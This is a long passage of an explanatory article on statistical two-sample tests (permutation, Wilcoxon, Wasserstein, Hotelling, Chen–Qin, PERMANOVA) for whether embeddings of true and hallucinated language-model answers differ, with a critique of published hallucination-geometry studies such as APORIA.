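# Statistical tests for differences between the embeddings of true and hallucinated language-model answers

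## What would it mean for true and hallucinated answers to occupy different regions?

A large language model generates text one word fragment at a time, partly at random, and some of its fluent answers are false. Researchers call such false or invented content hallucination. Some of them study it by turning each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space, and asking whether hallucinated answers lie in a different part of that space from true ones. If they did, software could flag a doubtful answer by its position, without looking up the fact. But any two finite sets of points differ somehow, so researchers use a two-sample test, which estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference between the two sets. "Different regions" can also mean several things, and a test result that supports one of them may have no bearing on the others.

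### From one question to two labelled groups

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten models of 7 to 32 billion parameters 200 questions and collected 150 answers from each model to each question. They kept the sampling settings fixed, so each model's answers to the same question varied only by chance. One question was "Who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020?" Some answers correctly named the World Food Programme. Another named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Al Gore, who shared the prize in 2007.

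Each answer must then be labelled as true (factually correct) or hallucinated (containing false or invented content). Studies judge correctness by different standards. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes between incorrectness relative to a source text, to real-world facts and to an instruction. Answers to the Nobel question are judged against real-world facts. Ricco's team had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the answers, and had people check 1,000 of its labels. The people and Claude agreed on 87.9% of them. Of the 121 disagreements, 117 were answers that the people accepted and Claude had marked as hallucinated, often because a correct answer included unrequested extra information. Ricco and colleagues consider this strictness harmless because true answers mixed in with the hallucinated ones can only make the two groups harder to tell apart. That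 would hold if the errors were random. But errors that fall mostly on answers with additions or repetitions also remove more varied answers from the true group, which may make that group look tighter than it is.

Labeling answers by the model that produced them takes less work. In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) labeled every answer from Llama 2 as hallucinated and every answer from Llama 3 as true, because they asked about events after Llama 2's training data ended.

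An answer's embedding is the vector that represents it, and researchers obtain it in two ways. The first is to pass the finished text to a sentence encoder, a separate model that returns a vector of fixed length. The encoder in the Nobel example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, returns 384 numbers. Its developers trained it on more than a billion sentence pairs so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The second is to take a hidden state, the vector of activations at a given layer and token of the model that processes the answer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses hidden states from a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and 1,999 question-answer pairs. It projects each hidden state onto a single direction, fixed beforehand with 50 examples, and reports an average position of +0.0255 for correct answers and −0.0084 for incorrect ones.

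*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) treats a model's answer to a question as a random draw from a distribution over possible answers, and uses an embedding function to map each draw to a point in a space of fixed dimension. Sorting these points by truth label gives two distributions, F for true answers and G for hallucinated ones. We observe only samples from F and G, and these are often unequal in size. At the average hallucination rate of 80.9% that Ricco and colleagues found, a question with 150 answers yields about 29 points from F and 121 from G.

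### The null hypothesis and the permutation test

The null hypothesis is the statement that an analyst tries to refute with a test, here F = G. The analyst chooses a statistic T that tends to be larger when the groups are further apart, such as the distance between their average vectors. The p-value is the probability of getting a T at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

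Computing that probability from a formula would require knowing the shape of F and G. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the labels. The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher's experiment of 1935, which *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) describes. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first, so Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70, which is the p-value of a perfect score. For embeddings, the procedure is as follows.

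1. Compute T with the real labels.
2. Pool the vectors and deal the labels out again at random, keeping the two group sizes.
3. Compute T for the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the shuffle m times, and let b be the number of shuffles in which T is at least as large as it was with the real labels.
5. Report p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If F = G, the labels carry no information about where the points lie, so the real labelling is one of many equally likely ones, and its T is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test rejects a true null hypothesis with a probability no higher than the chosen threshold, for any statistic and sample size, and for vectors as well as single numbers. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis shuffling the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations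 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests as tests of exchangeability itself. A data set that pools answers to many questions can violate exchangeability for reasons unrelated to truth.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the last step adds one to both b and m. The real labelling is one of the possible labellings, so a complete enumeration could never give a p-value of zero, and a random sample of shuffles should not give one either. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so the naive fraction b/m is zero with probability 1/(m + 1). Ricco's team shuffled the labels 100 times per question, which makes the smallest valid p-value 1/101, or about 0.01. An analyst who used b/m on all 2,000 combinations of model and question would expect about 20 p-values of zero even if no difference existed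 anywhere.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false, which depends on the size of the difference, the statistic and the number of answers. Ricco and colleagues measured the effect of the number of answers by drawing smaller subsets of their data, keeping the models and the encoder the same. With 10 answers per question, a permutation test that compared the distances inside the two groups found a significant difference in 7.3% of the combinations of model and question. With 30 answers it found one in 30.8%, and with all 150 in 65.4%. A test at the 0.05 level rejects up to 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the rate at 10 answers is barely higher than chance alone could produce. A report of "no significant difference" from a study of that size is therefore weak evidence that no difference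 exists.

Effect size is how large a difference is, which is separate from how sure we can be that it is not zero. Suppose F and G are round clouds of equal spread whose centres lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With 1,000 answers in each group, a test along the line between the centres typically gives a p-value near 0.00001. Yet the best possible boundary between the clouds leaves 46% of the answers on the wrong side, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Likewise, the gap of 0.034 between correct and incorrect hidden states is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the individual scores vary. One of the six principles in the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. Mistaking significance for a large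 effect is still common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that even some people with advanced statistical training believe significance implies a large or meaningful effect.

### Four claims

When somebody writes that true and hallucinated answers occupy different regions, the sentence may assert any of the following.

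| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The distributions differ | F ≠ G, in any respect whatever |
| The centres differ | The mean vector of F is not the mean vector of G |
| The groups barely overlap | Some rule sorts new answers to the same question with few errors |
| One boundary separates them for every question | A single rule sorts answers to all questions, including new ones, with few errors |

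Rejecting F = G establishes only that the distributions differ. For a single question this is a very weak conclusion, because F = G could hardly have been true. The label depends on what the text says, and so does the embedding. If identical texts always get the same label, and no two different texts share a vector, then F and G do not have a single point in common. Answers that name the World Food Programme and answers that name Al Gore are different texts, and an encoder that failed to distinguish them would be a poor encoder. So a significant result for one question mostly confirms that the sample was large enough and the statistic suitable. (It is also why the claim about overlap has to concern new answers. A rule that memorised the old ones would always separate them.)

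A difference between centres is more informative, but a permutation test does not automatically establish one, even when T is the distance between the two means. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) points out that shuffling simulates the case where F and G are identical, not merely equal in mean. If the groups differ in both spread and size, the test can therefore reject even when the centres coincide. The paper's large-sample formulas can be used to calculate an example in one dimension. If one group holds a fifth of the answers and has twice the standard deviation of the other, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 18% of the time when the means are equal. If the larger group has twice the standard deviation instead, the rate falls below 1%, so the test will tend to miss real differences between the centres.

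Little overlap is what a detector needs, and in the original embedding space the evidence for it is thin. Ricco's team found that the average distance between a true and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within the groups, and they describe the distributions of these distances as substantially overlapping. (A ratio near one does not prove that the clouds themselves overlap, since in hundreds of dimensions well-separated clouds can have it too.)

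The claim that a single boundary works across questions is much stronger. For each question, Ricco and colleagues computed the direction that best separated the two groups, then compared these directions across questions for the same model. The average cosine similarity was 0.058, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the encoder receives only the answer, no amount of data can make a single boundary classify every answer correctly, because the same sentence can be true for one question and false for another. For example, "The winner was *Parasite*" is true of the 2020 Oscar for best picture and false of the 2020 BAFTA for best film, but the encoder maps it to the same point.

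### Three toy cases

Two dimensions are enough to show how the claims come apart. In each case below the two groups are equally large.

**Same centre, unequal spread.** Let F be a round normal cloud with standard deviation 1, and G a round normal cloud with the same centre and standard deviation 2. The clouds overlap considerably. Even the best rule, which counts answers within a circle of radius 1.9 around the common centre as true, misclassifies 26% of all answers. A statistic based on the distance between the means is unsuited to detecting this difference, because the means are equal. This case supports only the claim that the distributions differ. It is also close to the hypothesis of Ricco and colleagues, who expected true answers to agree with one another and hallucinated ones to scatter.

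**Different centres, equal spread.** If both clouds have standard deviation 1 and G is moved sideways by a distance d, the distributions and the centres differ for any nonzero d, but the groups barely overlap only when d is large. The best boundary is the straight line halfway between the centres, and it misplaces 31% of answers at d = 1 and 2.3% at d = 4. *A novel hallucination classification framework* (2025) compares centres in real embeddings. It averages the vectors of model answers and of reference answers, all from the same MiniLM encoder, and takes a larger distance between the two averages as a sign of hallucination.

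Models' wrong answers could plausibly produce either pattern. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compares two language models, LLaDA and Dream, on 347 prompts where both hallucinated, using three answers per model for each prompt. LLaDA repeated one wrong answer on 69.8% of the prompts, while Dream gave varied wrong answers on 63.7%. The embeddings of a repeated wrong answer should form a compact cluster with its own centre. Those of varied wrong answers should spread more widely, though they need not be centred on the true answers. The kind of difference a study finds may therefore depend on which model it examines.

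**Equal mean and covariance, different shape.** Let F again be the round cloud with standard deviation 1. Let G consist of four tight clumps, each with standard deviation 0.1, placed above, below, left and right of the centre at a distance of 1.41. The clumps could represent four wrong laureates that a model names equally often. Their symmetry gives G the same mean as F, and at this distance the covariance matrices also agree. A test that compares only means and covariances will therefore miss the difference, however many answers it gets. Yet the groups barely overlap, and a rule that draws a small circle around each clump misclassifies only about 4% of the answers. In this case the distributions differ and the groups barely overlap, but the centres are the same, so the four claims do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before it.

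None of the three cases bears on whether one boundary separates the groups for every question, because each of them depicts a single question.

A clustering algorithm run on that last picture would probably find the four clumps, and many papers call such groups "clusters". In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), for example, the clusters are 40 groups in the embedding space of the language model BERT, and they do not correspond to true and hallucinated answers. Because a clustering algorithm forms groups by putting nearby points together, those groups will look separate on almost any test. Truth labels come from checking answers against the facts, so the true and hallucinated groups may or may not be separate. Here, "cluster" means a labelled group, either all the true answers or all the hallucinated ones, even when its points are scattered or fall into several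 clumps.

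## What do distances within each group show?

If true answers agree with one another and hallucinated ones scatter, two true answers should usually lie closer together than two hallucinated ones. An analyst can check this by measuring the distance between every two answers with the same label, then comparing the list for true answers with the list for hallucinated ones. Both studies led by Ricco do this. The method reduces a comparison in hundreds of dimensions to one between single numbers. However, the lists contain far more distances than there are answers, so standard tests overstate the evidence. Distances within a group also don't show where the group lies.

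### The 2025 study

In the earlier of the two studies, Ricco and colleagues had GPT-4 write 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023, such as how the global economy performed. They collected up to 16 answers to each question from each of two models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), to compare distances. They set aside up to four more from each model to test a classifier. They counted all Llama 2 answers as hallucinated and all Llama 3 answers as true, so any other difference between the two models is also a difference between the groups.

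The program KeyBERT extracted one to ten keywords from each answer, and the language model BERT turned those keywords, rather than the whole answer, into a vector of 768 numbers. One Llama 3 answer about the economy had drifted into a long list of countries, and its keywords included "haiti" and "bahama". Two answers with the same keywords get the same vector, so some distances are exactly zero.

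To measure distance, the study used the Minkowski family:

d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. The study also tried p = 0.5, which gives many small differences more weight relative to a few large ones. Three values of p, ten numbers of keywords and seven numbers of answers per question (the even numbers from 4 to 16) make 210 comparisons between the two groups. Ricco and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon test to each and got a p-value below 0.01 every time. They call the difference "scale free" because it appeared in every configuration. However, the configurations are not separate replications, because each larger set of answers contains the smaller ones and the three distances use the same vectors.

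The size of the difference varied more than the p-values indicate. The study measured it partly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For Euclidean distance and 16 answers per question, the divergence was 0.068 with one keyword, 0.017 with two, and 0.138 with ten. The clearest difference was in the upper quarter of the distances, which were longer in the hallucinated group.

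The study also used the distances to classify new answers, and its abstract gives an accuracy of 66%. Guessing would score 50%, since the test set held the same number of answers from each model. But 66% is the best result among 210 configurations, and the worst is 41%. The best result comes from a configuration with p = 0.5, but the 70 configurations with that distance average 50.5%, and half of them score below 50%. Configurations with a single keyword did better, scoring between 58% and 66% for every distance and number of answers. So the distances probably do help to classify answers, but by less than the 66% suggests.

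### 523,776 distances from 1,024 answers

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also known as the Mann–Whitney U test, ranks the distances from both groups together and adds up the ranks of one group. This is equivalent to counting how often a distance from the hallucinated group is longer than a distance from the true group. If the two kinds of distance had the same distribution, that would happen in half of all comparisons, and the test asks whether the observed share is too far from a half to be chance. (The 2025 paper says only "Wilcoxon test". The other test of that name, the signed-rank test, needs paired observations, which two separate groups of answers do not supply.)

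The standard formula for the p-value treats each distance as an independent observation. With 64 questions and 16 answers to each, a group has 1,024 answers, which form 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs. Each answer is in 1,023 of those pairs. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 went off topic and produced a string of inspirational quotations. A single answer like that can add 1,023 long distances to its group, and the formula treats them as independent even though they all involve the same answer.

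How much this matters depends on the data. For a simple example, suppose both groups come from the same spherical normal distribution in hundreds of dimensions. Let U be the share of comparisons in which the distance from the hallucinated group is longer.

- If all the distances were independent, the standard deviation of U would be √(1/(6 × 523,776)), or about 0.00056.
- Two squared distances that share an answer have a correlation of 1/4 in this cloud. If each distance is replaced by its rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the covariance between two that share an answer is C = arcsin(1/8)/2π, or about 0.020.
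- The actual standard deviation of U is then about √(8C/1,024), or 0.0125, which is 22 times as large as the formula assumes.

A rank-sum test at the 0.01 level would therefore reject a true null hypothesis about 91% of the time. The precision of U depends on the 1,024 answers in each group, and computing half a million distances from them adds very little precision. The two Llama models probably do write differently, so a valid test might well reject the null hypothesis too, but this test would usually give a p-value below 0.01 even without a difference.

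The 2025 distances also mostly measure how widely a model's answers range over the 64 topics, rather than how closely its answers to the same question agree. Only 64 × 120 = 7,680 of the 523,776 pairs, or 1.5%, consist of two answers to the same question. The other 98.5% compare answers to different questions, such as one about quantum computing and one about fashion. A model that always produced the same paragraph would therefore form a much tighter group than one that answered every question correctly.

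### Shuffling answers instead of distances

A permutation test solves the dependence problem if the analyst shuffles the labels of the answers rather than those of the distances. With four true and four hallucinated answers, each group has six within-group distances. If one hallucinated answer lies far from all the others, three of the six distances in its group are long.

Shuffling the 12 distances gives a different result from shuffling the labels of the eight answers, because the three long distances all involve the same unusual answer. If the analyst shuffles the distances, all three long ones land in the hallucinated group in only one shuffle out of 11, which looks like mild evidence that hallucinated answers scatter. If the analyst instead shuffles the labels and then works out which distances fall within each group, the three long distances always fall in the unusual answer's group.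 That is the hallucinated group half of the time, so the result is no longer evidence of scatter.

If true and hallucinated answers have the same distribution (F = G), then independent answers to one question are exchangeable, but the distances between them are not. The distance between answers 1 and 2 is related to the distance between answers 1 and 3, but not to the distance between answers 3 and 4. Rearranging the distances destroys this pattern, while shuffling the labels of the answers preserves it, because each answer in a shuffled group still contributes one distance for each other member of that group.

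In practice the analyst computes all the distances once, including those between the groups, and each shuffle only changes which of them count as within-group. For the 2025 data that would mean about 2.1 million distances. (Those data also pool 64 questions, so the shuffle would have to respect the questions as well.)

Another option is to use fewer distances. Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2024), in *A Two-Sample Test Based on Averaged Wilcoxon Rank Sums over Interpoint Distances*, point out that the ordinary Wilcoxon test needs no adjustment if no two distances share a point. For 1,024 answers, this would leave 512 distances per group. They note that a test based on all distances generally has clearly more power, so their test averages the rank sum over all possible selections of independent distances and uses a variance that accounts for the shared points. In large-sample theory, this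 gives a valid p-value without shuffling.

### The design of APORIA

Ricco and colleagues removed several of these problems in a 2026 study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their framework, APORIA, compares only answers that the same model gave to the same question, and it embeds the whole answer. One of its two tests shuffles the answers' labels.

The 200 questions come from 100 templates, each asked about 2020 and about 2022. Of the templates, 58 concern sport, 24 entertainment, and 18 other matters such as Nobel Prizes and international summits. The ten models are base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The models were prompted to give clear and extensive answers with added details, so an answer could name the right winner and still contain something false.

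Comparing distances within a group requires several answers in that group, so Ricco and colleagues dropped every combination of model and question with fewer than five true or fewer than five hallucinated answers. This removed 22.3% of the combinations on average and left 231,473 of the 300,000 answers. The results therefore apply only to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Some of the remaining groups are still very small, and a group of five answers has only ten distances. A more typical question, with 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers, has 406 distances within the true group, 7,260 within the hallucinated group and 3,509 between the groups.

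For each combination, the study compared the distances within the true group with those within the hallucinated group, using both the rank-sum test, with its usual formula, and a permutation test based on the Wasserstein distance.

### Wasserstein distance for single numbers

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. In many dimensions, finding the best way to move it is a hard optimisation problem. For single numbers, the best way is simply to match the smallest value in one distribution with the smallest in the other, the next smallest with the next smallest, and so on.

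The general formula uses quantiles. Let Q(t) be the value below which a fraction t of a distribution lies, so that Q(0.5) is the median. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantile functions of the two distributions, then

W = ∫₀¹ |Q₁(t) − Q₂(t)| dt.

W is the average gap between the two distributions at the same quantile. Suppose three true answers have within-group distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three hallucinated answers have 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and W is their average, 0.3. Quantiles also make it possible to compare lists of different lengths, such as 406 distances with 7,260. (The APORIA paper gives a more general form that raises the gaps to a power. The version here uses the gaps themselves.)

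APORIA first reduces each cloud of embeddings to a list of within-group distances. It then computes the Wasserstein distance W between the two lists, not between the clouds.

W is also never negative and stays the same if the two groups swap labels, so it does not show which group has the longer distances. The hypothesis behind APORIA is that true answers are more tightly packed than hallucinated ones, but W could be just as large if true answers were more scattered.

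The observed W averaged 1.02 over the ten models, compared with 0.34 when Ricco and colleagues shuffled the labels. The shuffled average is above zero because two finite lists always differ somewhat. These numbers are in the units of the embedding space, and the paper plots the individual distances on a scale from 0 to 8. Yi-1.5-9B had the largest average W, at 1.81 compared with 0.44 under shuffling, and Gemma-2-9B had the smallest, at 0.78 compared with 0.32.

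The study repeated the comparison after stemming the answers, which reduces words such as "answered" and "answering" to a common root. The observed average fell to 0.82 and the shuffled average to 0.31, so most of the difference remained after stemming.

### Three criteria, three success rates

Ricco and colleagues checked whether each combination of model and question met three criteria: a rank-sum p-value below 0.05, a permutation p-value below 0.05, and an observed W larger than the average W under shuffled labels. They also applied the criteria to random subsets of the answers. The table gives the percentage of combinations that met each criterion, for the main data and for a replication based on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions.

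| Answers per question | Main data: rank-sum test | Main data: permutation test | Main data: W above shuffled mean | CoQA: rank-sum test | CoQA: permutation test | CoQA: W above shuffled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 79.1 | 30.8 | 20.4 | 87.1 |
| 20 | 29.4 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 91.4 |
| 50 | 56.8 | 44.4 | 86.1 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 93.2 |
| 150 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 88.1 | 83.9 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

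The apparently strongest result, 88.1% for the main data (87.6% in a separate table in the paper), is the share of combinations in which the observed W exceeds the average shuffled W, which is not a statistical test. If the labels meant nothing, nearly half of the combinations would still be expected to meet this criterion. A 5% test requires a value that only one shuffle in 20 would reach. The two standards differ most with 10 answers, where 79.1% of the combinations pass the first and 7.3% pass the second. The slides by Ricco and colleagues nevertheless present the range across models, 81.5% to 94.5%, under the title "Above chance, across the board".

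That title fairly describes the collection as a whole. If no combination had a difference, about half should exceed the shuffled average, and far more than half do. But the criterion cannot identify which combinations have a difference, so 88.1% is not the share of questions with a demonstrated difference.

The problem of shared answers affects the rank-sum test's 83.7%. When 29 true and 121 hallucinated answers are all drawn from the round normal cloud, the formula-based test at the 0.05 level rejects in about 63% of cases, although the two groups have the same distribution. With 50 answers split in the same proportion, it rejects in about 40% of cases, and with 20 answers, in about 20%. Real embeddings do not form round clouds, so these figures are not estimates of the study's error rate. But they show that the percentages in the rank-sum column could rise steeply with the number of answers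 even if true and hallucinated answers had the same distribution.

With 10 answers, the result instead depends mainly on how few true answers there are. A typical draw contains two true answers and eight hallucinated ones, which gives one distance within the true group and 28 within the hallucinated group. Even if the single distance is the shortest of all 29, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/29, or 0.069, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis in such a draw.

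This leaves 65.4% as the best-supported of the three figures. A valid test detected a difference between the groups in about two thirds of the combinations, when at most 5% would be expected if the groups differed in none of them. The 18-point gap between 83.7% and 65.4% doesn't measure the rank-sum test's false positives, because the two tests differ in their statistics as well as in how they compute p-values.

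In the CoQA replication with 150 answers, the permutation test rejects in 91.4% of combinations, compared with 83.9% for the rank-sum test. The rank-sum test responds when distances in one group tend to be longer than those in the other. Suppose all the distances in the true group are close to 1, while half of those in the hallucinated group are close to 0.5 and half are close to 1.5. Neither group tends to have longer distances, so the rank-sum test is unlikely to detect the difference, but W is about 0.5. Short answers could easily produce this pattern, because if a model keeps repeating a few wrong answers, the distances among them are either almost zero or quite long. The study does not isolate the effect of distances sharing answers, which would require taking a single statistic, such as the rank sum, and comparing its p-value from the formula with its p-value from shuffling.

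The replication used 199 CoQA questions and three older models, OPT-6.7B and two sizes of Llama 2, again with 150 answers each. Ricco and colleagues attribute the higher rates with few answers to the more even balance between the groups, since the models hallucinated 66% of the time instead of 81%. The labels may matter too, because the replication counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, reached 0.5. Answers that share much of their wording with the same reference also share wording with one another, so this rule makes the true group somewhat compact whether or not correct answers naturally agree. CoQA therefore supports the claim about true answers less strongly than its higher percentages suggest.

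In the main data, the balance between true and hallucinated answers also affects the result. Ricco and colleagues sorted questions by their share of true answers. On the balanced questions, the rank-sum test found a significant difference for all ten models, but it found no significant difference for four of them on the mostly hallucinated questions, which are the usual case for these models.

### Equal distances in different places

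The permutation test on within-group distances supports the claim that F and G differ. It also gives some information about how they differ, because within-group distances reflect a distribution's spread but not its location. The average squared distance between two draws from a distribution is exactly twice its total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

This is easy to prove with an example. Let F be N(0, I), the round normal cloud with standard deviation 1 centred on the origin. Let G be N(m, I), the same cloud moved by a vector m. A draw from F is a random vector Z, and a draw from G is m + Z. The difference between two draws from F is Z₁ − Z₂. The difference between two draws from G is

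(m + Z₁) − (m + Z₂) = Z₁ − Z₂.

The shift cancels when we compute the distance between two points in the same group, so the distances within the two groups have exactly the same distribution, whether m is zero or so large that the clouds do not overlap. The same holds for any two distributions, normal or not, if one is a shifted copy of the other. If true answers all named one laureate and hallucinated answers all named another, with the same variety of phrasing around each name, a comparison of within-group distances could not detect the difference.

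If the two clouds are far apart, a permutation test based on W does even worse than this suggests, rejecting less often than the 5% it would reach if F and G were identical. After a shuffle, each group contains points from both clouds, in proportions that differ by chance. The group with the more even mixture has more long distances, so the shuffled values of W become large. The observed W stays small because shifting a whole group does not change the distances within it. In the main data, the observed W was below the shuffled average in about 12% of the combinations. Some of these may be cases where the groups have similar spread and different centres, but the published percentages are not enough to confirm this.

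The distances between the groups do reflect the shift. In the example, the average squared distance is 2d within either group, where d is the number of dimensions, and 2d + |m|² between a draw from F and a draw from G. A distance-based test can therefore detect every kind of difference only if it includes the between-group distances.

### The theorem of Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński

Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński (1996), in *Reducing multidimensional two-sample data to one-dimensional interpoint comparisons*, proved that two multidimensional distributions are equal if and only if the distances within the first group, within the second group, and between the groups all have the same distribution. As Betken and colleagues restate the theorem, it assumes independent draws from distributions that have densities, along with four further conditions.

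1. The integrals of f² and g² are finite.
2. The density of the difference between a draw from G and a draw from F behaves regularly at zero, in the sense that its average over smaller and smaller balls around zero tends to its value there.
3. The distance between two points is zero only if the points coincide.
4. Moving both points by the same vector leaves their distance unchanged, and multiplying both by a number a multiplies the distance by |a|.

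Euclidean distance and all the Minkowski distances in the 2025 study meet the last two conditions. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, does not. For example, the vectors x and 2x are different points, but the cosine distance between them is zero because they point in the same direction.

Very short distances explain why the theorem works. The probability that two draws from F lie within a tiny distance r of each other is approximately the volume of a ball of radius r multiplied by ∫f². For two draws from G the second factor is ∫g², and for one draw from each it is ∫fg. If the three distributions of distances are equal, these three integrals must be equal as well. Then

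∫(f − g)² = ∫f² − 2∫fg + ∫g² = 0,

and this is possible only if f and g are the same.

Embeddings of text have no density, because there are only countably many texts. A model may also give the same answer twice, so two points can be at a distance of exactly zero. The argument still works, and is simpler, with the probability of zero distance in place of the probability of a tiny distance. This probability is Σp² within the first group, Σq² within the second and Σpq between them, where p and q are the probabilities of each possible vector in the first and second groups. If all three are equal, Σ(p − q)² is zero and the distributions are the same.

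Both comparisons in the theorem are necessary. The shifted cloud shows that comparing the two within-group distributions with each other is not enough. Comparing just one of them with the between-group distribution is not enough either. For example, let F be the standard normal distribution on a line, and let G be the same distribution folded at zero, so that every negative value becomes positive. Because F is symmetric around zero, distances from draws of F to −2 have the same distribution as distances to 2. Folding therefore does not change the between-group distances, which have the same distribution as the distances within F, with an average of 1.13. Only the distances within G differ, with an average of 0.66.

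The test by Betken and colleagues compares the distances within one sample with the distances between the two samples. A rejection indicates that F and G differ. In this example, however, the test cannot detect the difference at any sample size if it uses the distances within the normal sample. It would detect the difference if it used the distances within the folded sample instead.

In APORIA, Ricco and colleagues compute the between-group distances for every combination of model and question, but use them only in plots and in a ratio of averages, not in the rank-sum test or the permutation test. So in the 34.6% of combinations where the permutation test was not significant with 150 answers, the true and hallucinated answers may still lie in different parts of the embedding space.

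## Do the groups differ in centre or only in spread?

To find out whether true and hallucinated answers have different centres, an analyst has to compare their mean vectors. Two samples almost never have the same mean, even when they come from the same distribution, and the gap that chance produces depends on how spread out the groups are. Suppose there are n₁ true answers with total variance V₁ and n₂ hallucinated answers with total variance V₂. Let D be the distance between the two sample means, and Δ the distance between the centres of F and G themselves. Over repeated samples, the average of D² is

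Δ² + V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂.

A test for different centres checks whether D² is larger than the last two terms can explain. The available tests differ mainly in how they estimate those terms, and a poor estimate can make a difference in spread look like a difference in centres.

### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's test, the classical choice, measures the gap between the means relative to the variation in the same direction:

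T² = (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two mean vectors, and S is the pooled covariance matrix, an average of the two groups' covariance matrices with weights n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the inverse of S divides the squared gap between the means in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance. A gap of 1 then counts 16 times as much where the standard deviation is 0.5 as where it is 2. In one dimension, T² is the square of the ordinary t statistic.

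Hotelling's T² test assumes that both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. If they also have the same centre, then T² multiplied by (n₁ + n₂ − d − 1)/(d(n₁ + n₂ − 2)) follows an F distribution, which gives an exact p-value. Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and d is the number of dimensions. Answers to a single question fit these assumptions badly. Repeated answers have identical embeddings, which would not occur in samples from a normal distribution, and if hallucinated answers scatter more than true ones, the covariance matrices are not equal.

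The number of dimensions is a more basic obstacle. With 150 answers and an encoder that returns 384 numbers for each, S is computed from 150 deviations from the group means. The deviations in each group add up to zero, so at most 148 of them are linearly independent. S therefore has zero variance in at least 236 directions and cannot be inverted. T² is undefined unless there are at least 386 answers. Even then the test may perform poorly, because it loses power as the number of dimensions approaches the number of observations, as *Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) shows. Pooling many questions would provide enough answers, but S would then mostly describe how the topics vary.

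### Tests that do not invert the covariance matrix

Bai and Saranadasa drop the inverse and use the plain squared distance between the means. From it they subtract the amount that chance would contribute if the groups had equal covariance matrices:

D² − (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr S.

The trace, tr S, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, and an analyst can compute it however few answers there are. If the groups have the same centre, the whole expression averages zero. Dividing it by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a number to compare with the standard normal distribution.

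The Chen–Qin test, published in 2010, does not assume equal covariance matrices. It estimates the contribution of each group separately, using the sample variances V̂₁ and V̂₂:

D² − V̂₁/n₁ − V̂₂/n₂.

The average of this expression is exactly Δ², whatever the spread of the groups. Chen and Qin write it in terms of inner products between pairs of answers and leave out the product of each answer with itself, because those products inflate D².

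Both tests give up Hotelling's weighting by variance. Suppose the centres differ by half a standard deviation in one coordinate. If that coordinate has variance 1, the difference adds 0.25 to Δ², but if it has variance 0.01, the difference adds only 0.0025. A consistent difference in a coordinate that hardly varies can therefore disappear among the larger ones. Feng, Zou and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Sample Behrens-Fisher Problem for High-Dimensional Data*, propose a scale-invariant test for this reason. (The Behrens–Fisher problem is that of comparing means when the variances may differ.)

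The normal approximation also requires that no single direction dominates the variation. This condition could easily fail when the answers to a question alternate between two names. In the extreme case, all the variation lies along one line. A Bai–Saranadasa test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis about 7% of the time in large samples, which is tolerable, but a test at the 1% level does so almost 4% of the time.

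### PERMANOVA

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare sites by the abundance of dozens of species, often with fewer sites than species. Anderson (2001), in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*, proposed a test that needs only the distances between observations and gets its p-value by shuffling the group labels. The test is now called PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance).

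The test relies on an identity. For any n points, the sum of the squared distances to their mean equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by n. To see why, let rᵢ be the deviation of point i from the mean. The deviations add up to zero, so

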